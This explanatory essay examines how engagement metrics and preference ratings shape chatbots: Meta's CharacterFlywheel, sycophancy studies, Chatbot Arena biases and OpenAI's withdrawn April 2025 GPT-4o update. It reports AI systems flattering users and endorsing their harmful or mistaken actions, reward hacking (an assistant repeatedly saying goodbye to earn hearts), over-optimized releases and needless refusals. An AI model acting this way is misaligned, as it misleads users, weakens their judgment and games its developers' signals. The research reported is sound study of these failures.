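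Nie and colleagues also trained models directly on user behavior. One predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes, and another predicts whether the user will give a thumbs-up. These come closest to Chai's labels, but the team decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that thumbs-up data encourages flattery. Another was that users give positive signals far more often in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a model can predict well by distinguishing romantic role-play from image requests, without judging the reply.

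### From scores to a new model

The two behavioral models do help with rejection sampling, the next stage. For each prompt, the team picks a suitable model from a pool, has it write several replies, and keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold. The pool includes models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta considers too costly to run for users. The 70-billion-parameter model that users will talk to then trains on the kept replies, together with data on safety, image generation and general skills. The kept replies therefore affect how the next model writes, whereas at Chai a winning draft was only sent to one user.

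A short round of direct preference optimization fixes urgent safety and style problems. This technique trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning then focuses on engagement. In the method Meta settled on, the model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and training favors those that the reward model scores above the group's average. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from earlier versions.

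Some habits become more common during this stage for reasons that have little to do with the reward. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so it could not score replies higher for using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The main reward in CharacterFlywheel is thus a prediction of annotators' opinions. User behavior enters mostly through A/B tests, which the team used to choose training methods as well as which model to release. It compared two reinforcement learning methods in a live test and adopted the one that gave 1.5 percent more engagement breadth. It also compared prompts from the latest model's conversations with prompts from older ones, and the newer prompts gave 10.6 percent more depth. Engineers propose changes and choose among them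 based on usage logs, which still optimizes for engagement, though more slowly than a training signal would.

### Breadth and depth

Written as formulas, engagement breadth and depth, and the lift from the control group to the test group, are:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total use ÷ number of users with any use

lift = 100 × (test group's figure ÷ control group's figure − 1)

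Imagine a seven-day test with 1,000 users in each group, where use means messages sent.

| | Control | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with any use | 500 | 480 | −4% |
| Active days, all users together | 1,400 | 1,470 | +5% |
| Breadth (active days ÷ 7,000) | 20% | 21% | +5% |
| Messages | 20,000 | 21,120 | +5.6% |
| Depth (messages ÷ users with any use) | 40 | 44 | +10% |

Both metrics rose even though 20 fewer people used the product, because those who did use it came on more days and each wrote more. A change that loses casual users and increases use among heavy users can therefore count as a success on both breadth and depth.

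### Eight releases and one failure

The table gives the results for the eight versions Meta released after the public launch. Each lift is the difference between a version and the one then in use, measured over a week. An asterisk marks a lift too small to distinguish from chance. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. "Internal" means conversations with staff and contractors.

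| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | False refusals, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% | n/a |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 30.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 28.5% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 26.5% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 19.3% |
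| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 14.9% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 20.4% |

Six of the eight versions improved on both metrics, not seven as Nie and colleagues write. Each metric rose in seven versions, but version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. In four of the six, both gains were statistically clear. New features produced some of the gains. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only chatbot and accounted for that version's whole gain. Version 10 began sending images unprompted.

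Even so, one release increased breadth of engagement by 8.8 percent and another increased depth by 19.4 percent, which shows that a company can train a chatbot to be more engaging.

Version 12, the over-optimized release, showed a warning sign before the live test. The reward model gave it a high win rate on user traffic but only 43.7 percent on internal conversations, where the old version scored better. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to training, which had pushed the chatbot toward replies unlike those annotators had ranked. For such replies, the reward model's scores were little more than guesses.

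Afterwards the team decided that the win rate should stay below 65 percent, ideally around 60, and that a wide gap between the user and internal figures should count as a red flag. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits and that the recovery in engagement confirms them. Yet version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on user traffic and the largest breadth gain, though it scored 64.0 percent on a second reward model, which reads both replies together. Version 11 had also passed 65 percent and done very well, so a high win rate alone looks like a poor warning sign. The gap between the user and internal win rates separates the cases better, at 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any such rule is tentative, though, because there was only one failure to learn from.

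### Did safety improve too?

Nie and colleagues conclude that a company can optimize for engagement, steerability and safety together. Steerability here means how well the chatbot stays in the character its creator described.

The evidence on steerability is fairly good, but most of it comes from before the launch. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. On a broader set of test conversations, the fall was smaller, from about 27 to 16 percent by version 15. Scores on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, rose from 59.2 percent in version 2 to 84.8 percent in version 7. They stayed between 81 and 87 percent from version 8 to version 14, the period of the large engagement gains. Steerability held up during that period but did not improve along with engagement.

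Nie and colleagues do not report how often any version of the chatbot produced a harmful reply, so a reader cannot compare the safety of version 15 with that of version 8. Meta uses classifiers to check new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and the system rejects what they flag. A new model must also pass automated tests and a review by a red team, people who try to provoke harmful replies.

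They do track false refusals, which fell by more than half on user traffic between versions 9 and 15. (Their main text describes a fall from over 20 percent to under 5, which does not match their detailed results, though both show a decrease.) The drop helps people with innocent requests but is weak evidence of safety, because a chatbot that refuses less in general may also refuse fewer harmful requests. Users dislike pointless refusals, so the measure probably tracks engagement more closely than it tracks harm.

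Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but did not measure users' well-being. Their "positive sentiment" score, which rose from 47 to 63 percent by version 8, measures the tone of the chatbot's replies, not users' mood.

An outside assessment was far less favorable. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated the versions of Meta AI that act like companions unsafe for anyone under 18 and found that Meta's chatbots readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to teenagers. The assessment covered Meta's products as teenagers encounter them, so it does not show whether any one CharacterFlywheel version was safer than the last.

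In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the tradeoff more directly in a separate Meta experiment on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts had relative to helpfulness and safety.

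| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions that trained on hearts. In their introduction, Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is generous given these results. They explain that users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

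The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The rise in goodbyes is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. People often send a heart when they say goodbye, so the assistant learned to say goodbye, in some cases turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's label for continued conversation would have penalized this behavior. Training on user satisfaction can thus lead a chatbot either to end conversations too early or to keep them from ending, depending on the measure used.

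### Predicting engagement without users

Every system so far depends on live tests, and only so many can be run. At Meta, a test takes a week and takes up users who could have been in another test. As a partial substitute, Han and colleagues ran ten past versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and found that the average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They warned that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

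The Meta group behind the six-hour classifier took on a signal of that harder kind in work published in September 2026. In their procedure, a candidate model writes the next reply in each of 4,832 stored conversations. The classifier scores each reply, and the team averages the scores and subtracts the average for the current model. A formula then converts the difference into a predicted change in engagement:

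predicted change = β₁ × (difference in classifier score) + β₂ × (difference in capability tier) + two further terms

The weights β come from past A/B tests, and everything on the right-hand side is available before any user sees the candidate. Li and colleagues fixed the formula first and then checked it against later tests. They summarize its accuracy with a measure called F1, which penalizes both wrong predictions and missed effects:

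F1 = 2 × correct predictions ÷ (firm predictions + clear results in live tests)

Of the 113 later comparisons, 68 had a clear result. The formula made 75 firm predictions, of which 58 were correct, so its F1 was (2 × 58) ÷ (75 + 68), or 81.1 percent. The classifier's uncorrected scores had an F1 of 34.3 percent.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the tier term. For the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers, the formula raised F1 from 3.0 to 97.1 percent. For the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 rose from 63.0 to 66.7 percent, a difference that could be chance. Meta uses the predictor to choose among checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and among system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). These choices mostly fall within one tier, so 66.7 percent is the more relevant figure. Live tests confirmed 25 of the formula's 42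 firm within-tier predictions, contradicted none, and showed no clear difference in the other 17 cases.

A predictor of this quality lets a team select for engagement with far fewer live tests. Suppose a team has room for three live tests, and its candidates' true effects on engagement follow a bell curve. If it tests three candidates picked at random, the best of them will lie, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If it first scores a hundred candidates with a predictor whose correlation with the true effect is only 0.5, the top-scoring candidate will lie, on average, about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, before any live test is run. The extra selection also favors whatever tends to accompany engagement, whether better answers or more flattery.

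Li and colleagues found ways to reduce the amount of scoring further. In one exploratory study, they chose points in conversations where the choice between a strong and a weak reply would matter most, and had a simulated user continue each conversation for three turns. With 250 such conversations, the classifier predicted live results slightly better than it did with 5,000 conversations and a single reply in each, and it needed a fifth as much scoring. Because they had tuned the method on the same comparisons, the advantage may be smaller on others.

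The predictor includes no measure of safety or well-being, and Li and colleagues acknowledge, "The optimization target is not user welfare." They warn that tuning a system toward the six-hour label could reward needlessly long interactions. They therefore want to use the predictor only to choose which candidates get a live test, and to use experiments and human review to decide what to launch. This guards against launching a bad candidate on the strength of a prediction, but a candidate that would have helped people without bringing them back sooner may never be tested.

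## What preference ratings reward

People usually give a preference rating within seconds of reading a reply, so they can reward only what they can notice in that time. They see length, layout, tone and agreement immediately, but checking a fact takes minutes. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague can tell at once which of two replies is more encouraging, but learns which was wiser only after talking to the colleague, when nobody is asking for a rating anymore.

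*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of facts, but did not significantly improve the judgments of crowdworkers. Even with a separate score for accuracy, people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

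### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports four tests of sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each test kept the facts the same and changed only what the user said about them. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument, a poem or a math solution when users said they liked it, and more negative feedback when users said they didn't. When users answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

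Those assistants are long out of date, but the team also looked for a cause in the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

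Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight α is how much the feature counts, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, the reply with more of it wins 56 percent of the time, which is about the largest effect any single feature had. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. A six-point advantage matters little in one comparison, but a reward model that learns it will apply it to every reply it scores.

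The team then used 266 misconceptions to directly compare preferences for truthful replies and replies that agreed with the user. For each misconception, they wrote a short correction and had a model write a fuller correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception. The persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred it to the short correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred the fuller correction to the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive reply 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the fuller correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so a user who held the misconception might be even more likely to prefer the persuasive reply.

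Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they tracked became less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated misattributions increased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can be only part of the cause. When the team added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations given to the reward model, it consistently favored less sycophantic replies, which suggests that a rater's instructions matter.

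### When agreement is right

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had a language model assign each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The model matched human judgments on about 92 percent of test items.

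They applied it to three collections of ratings. The first was the Anthropic data, for which crowdworkers imagined they had written the requests. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The third, Community Alignment, has annotators in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column covers only users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters.

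| Ratings | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that annotators like flattery and models learn to supply it. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. But the Chatbot Arena figure in the last column is large, and it comes from the only collection in which real users voted on their own questions. The gap there grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in the Anthropic data it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. People may want agreement most when the claim is their own and matters to them, but the collections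 differ in other ways too. Because the team trained no model on the data, it is also unknown how much of this preference a chatbot would learn.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal conflicts are where flattery could do the most damage, and tests based on factual claims often miss it there. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user and flattered them at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image. They measured it with an endorsement rate:

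endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the user's action ÷ replies that explicitly take either side

The researchers tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percent higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged against the poster in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

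The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one of the Reddit cases. The poster had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and faulted the park.

Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because it is almost exactly the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in the general requests. Two features of the design make the comparison look starker. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the team selected posts where humans had not affirmed the poster. The rates also exclude the many replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, the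 rate on general advice is based on 885 of the 3,027 questions.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of sycophantic replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either backed them or did not. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares the average ratings given by participants who got sycophantic replies with those given by participants who did not.

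| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live-chat effect on repair is about half a point on a seven-point scale, which is modest but came from a single conversation. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the flattering one. Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed these judgments. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain their effect.

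Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also placed more trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity, and in the live chat they were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. A company that trains on ratings like these, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data when preparing its April 2025 update, rewards its chatbot for taking the user's side.

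The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than love of flattery. In the live chats, the chatbot had only the participant's side of the story, and some participants may have been in the right. A participant's wish to return, reported minutes after a chat, also doesn't show that they would return.

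### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena turned votes of this kind into the best-known public ranking of AI models. A simple average of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and rescales the result to resemble a chess rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) ÷ 400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time, but the leading models are now much closer than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1,507 points, give or take 5, Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505, and the twentieth model with 1,482. A 25-point gap means voters would prefer the first model to the twentieth only about 54 percent of the time, so a slight preference for longer or livelier answers could reorder much of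 the list.

Chatbot Arena's operators tried to remove the effects of style in 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added each reply's length and its counts of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression.

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two replies in one feature, and each γ is how much that feature sways voters. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length. Replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. Length swayed voters far more than formatting did. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

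The correction can go too far, since some answers are longer because they explain more, and the regression does not separate that length from padding. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. Neither version corrects for agreement with the user. Correcting a ranking also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on them still trains on the voters' formatting preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1 percent biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias.

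### The Llama 4 dispute

Billions of dollars of investment came to depend partly on Chatbot Arena scores, as Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena score of a version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one it released for download. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

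Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises that score even if no variant is better than the others. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the luckiest of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. They also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

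In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators pointed out that the two scores for the identical models lie within each other's margins of error. They estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. They also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, and said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants and publication of every score.

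New votes remove the effect of luck, as LMArena says. But variants of a model usually differ, and then the winner is the one voters like best, so it will win new votes too. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a benchmark should help companies find their best models. However, a company choosing among 27 variants also selects for anything that wins votes, including length and cheerfulness, and more votes from the same kind of user can't correct for that.

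The site, now called Arena, has since become a large business. It reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Many of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

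In October 2026, Arena added an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking focuses on whether models take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models did well and a Claude Fable model came ninth, a different order from the September votes. The ranking covers deception that voters could easily overlook, but it does not focus on flattery.

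### What ratings catch

Preference ratings catch failures that safety tests miss, such as needless refusals and lectures. Voters on a public site also write new questions every day, which are harder for a developer to anticipate than a fixed test. And ratings let users decide what is useful, including things a developer might dismiss. A chapter in a Manning book on training with human feedback attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 partly to a more fun personality, and argues that this is a real benefit to users.

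Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not affect people's judgment, which gives that argument some support, because the harm came from what the reply endorsed. Warmth and agreement may be hard to separate in training, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

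AI judges can reward sycophancy, as human raters do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The team trained a small Llama model on instructions for 20 such values and, for comparison, on instructions that favored the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the instructions for the values and 36.9 percent with the instructions for their opposites. The difference is small, even though the team had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

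High ratings don't seem to require much sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found rates of inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.2 to 47.9 percent. Adding a short profile of the user, as a chatbot's memory feature might, raised the rate in every model, by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 came second in Arena's September vote, although its other strengths may have made up for disagreeing with people.

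## How test results decide a launch: the GPT-4o update of 2025

In April 2025, despite staff misgivings, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and soon withdrew it. The company's account of the decision differs in places from what employees later told reporters.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones in a single model. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" in its postmortem was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

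One change added a reward for replies that users would give a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could sometimes make sycophancy worse.

A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless can combine in this way. A user shares a poor business plan, and the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, a gap of 0.2. Users' ratings favor the flattering reply by 0.4. If those ratings have a weight of 0.4, they narrow the gap by only 0.16. Suppose the memory change alone would narrow it by 0.1, because the chatbot can now mention the user's past successes. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply gains 0.26 and comes out ahead, so training pushes the model toward flattery.

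The update then went through OpenAI's usual reviews.

| Review | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions with staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Passed |
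| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews specifically tested for sycophancy. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec already said the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style.

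The company therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test scores and a good A/B result. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT praised them absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential. OpenAI was also worried about more serious behavior, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

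OpenAI's account of what caused the problem changed slightly as it investigated. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects remarks from two employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the new reward, the memory change and the system message.

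In the postmortem, the company promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- add an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try some models before release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- improve its stored tests and A/B experiments, and add tests for sycophancy;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
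- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

The first promise is the most relevant to the April decision because it allows a concern that staff can't yet quantify to stop a release. But it doesn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, so a company under pressure to ship could keep the promise and still overrule the next objection.

### What employees told reporters

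Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers had built many candidate updates and narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH won the A/B test. Four employees said that HH users were more likely to return each day. In its postmortem, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns" as one of the things its A/B tests examine.

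The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew what the problem might be and could have run a quick test comparing HH with the previous version on questions where the user was wrong. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

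The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GG as sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

This points to a general weakness of A/B tests. They compare a new version with the one in use, so if each update flatters users slightly more than the last, every test shows only a small change. Running the same sycophancy test on every version would show the total increase.

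In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), Schechner, Jin and Hagey of the Wall Street Journal trace the reliance on user feedback to well before April. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Chatbot Arena did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model told the reporters that the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

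OpenAI disputes that it puts use above all else. It says its aim is "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that "we carefully balance user feedback with expert review", safety systems and extensive testing. The company also says it adjusted later training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

### What the A/B test could have detected

Even a well-run A/B test can easily miss a serious harm that affects few people. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users each group needs for a good chance of detecting a difference:

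users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of users who do something, such as return the next day, and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If 40 percent of users return and the company wants to detect a change of one percentage point, it needs 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.01², or 38,400 users in each group.

Suppose the new version also makes mental health crises a quarter more common. OpenAI later estimated, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the group with the old version would contain about 27 such people and the group with the new one about 34. Chance often produces a gap of that size. Detecting the increase reliably would take about 400,000 users per group.

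ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could have run a test that large. But it would also have had to count the crises, which it was not yet doing. The staff who disliked HH did not need such a large sample, because they could see from its replies how it treated people.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users objected that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers; Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that it changed course within 24 hours.

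Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

The evidence that safety reduced use is weak. Turley's message is evidence of how he interpreted the situation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures comparing use of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models also differed in ways other than safety. Users might have accepted GPT-5's firmer responses to delusions if its tone had been warmer.

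OpenAI tried to provide that warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's enthusiasm. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

That percentage probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and most users, who don't pay, could not select it. The number of people is also uncertain. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would mean several hundred thousand people.

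Some users protested again. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some users tried to build their own copies of the model through OpenAI's developer interface. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

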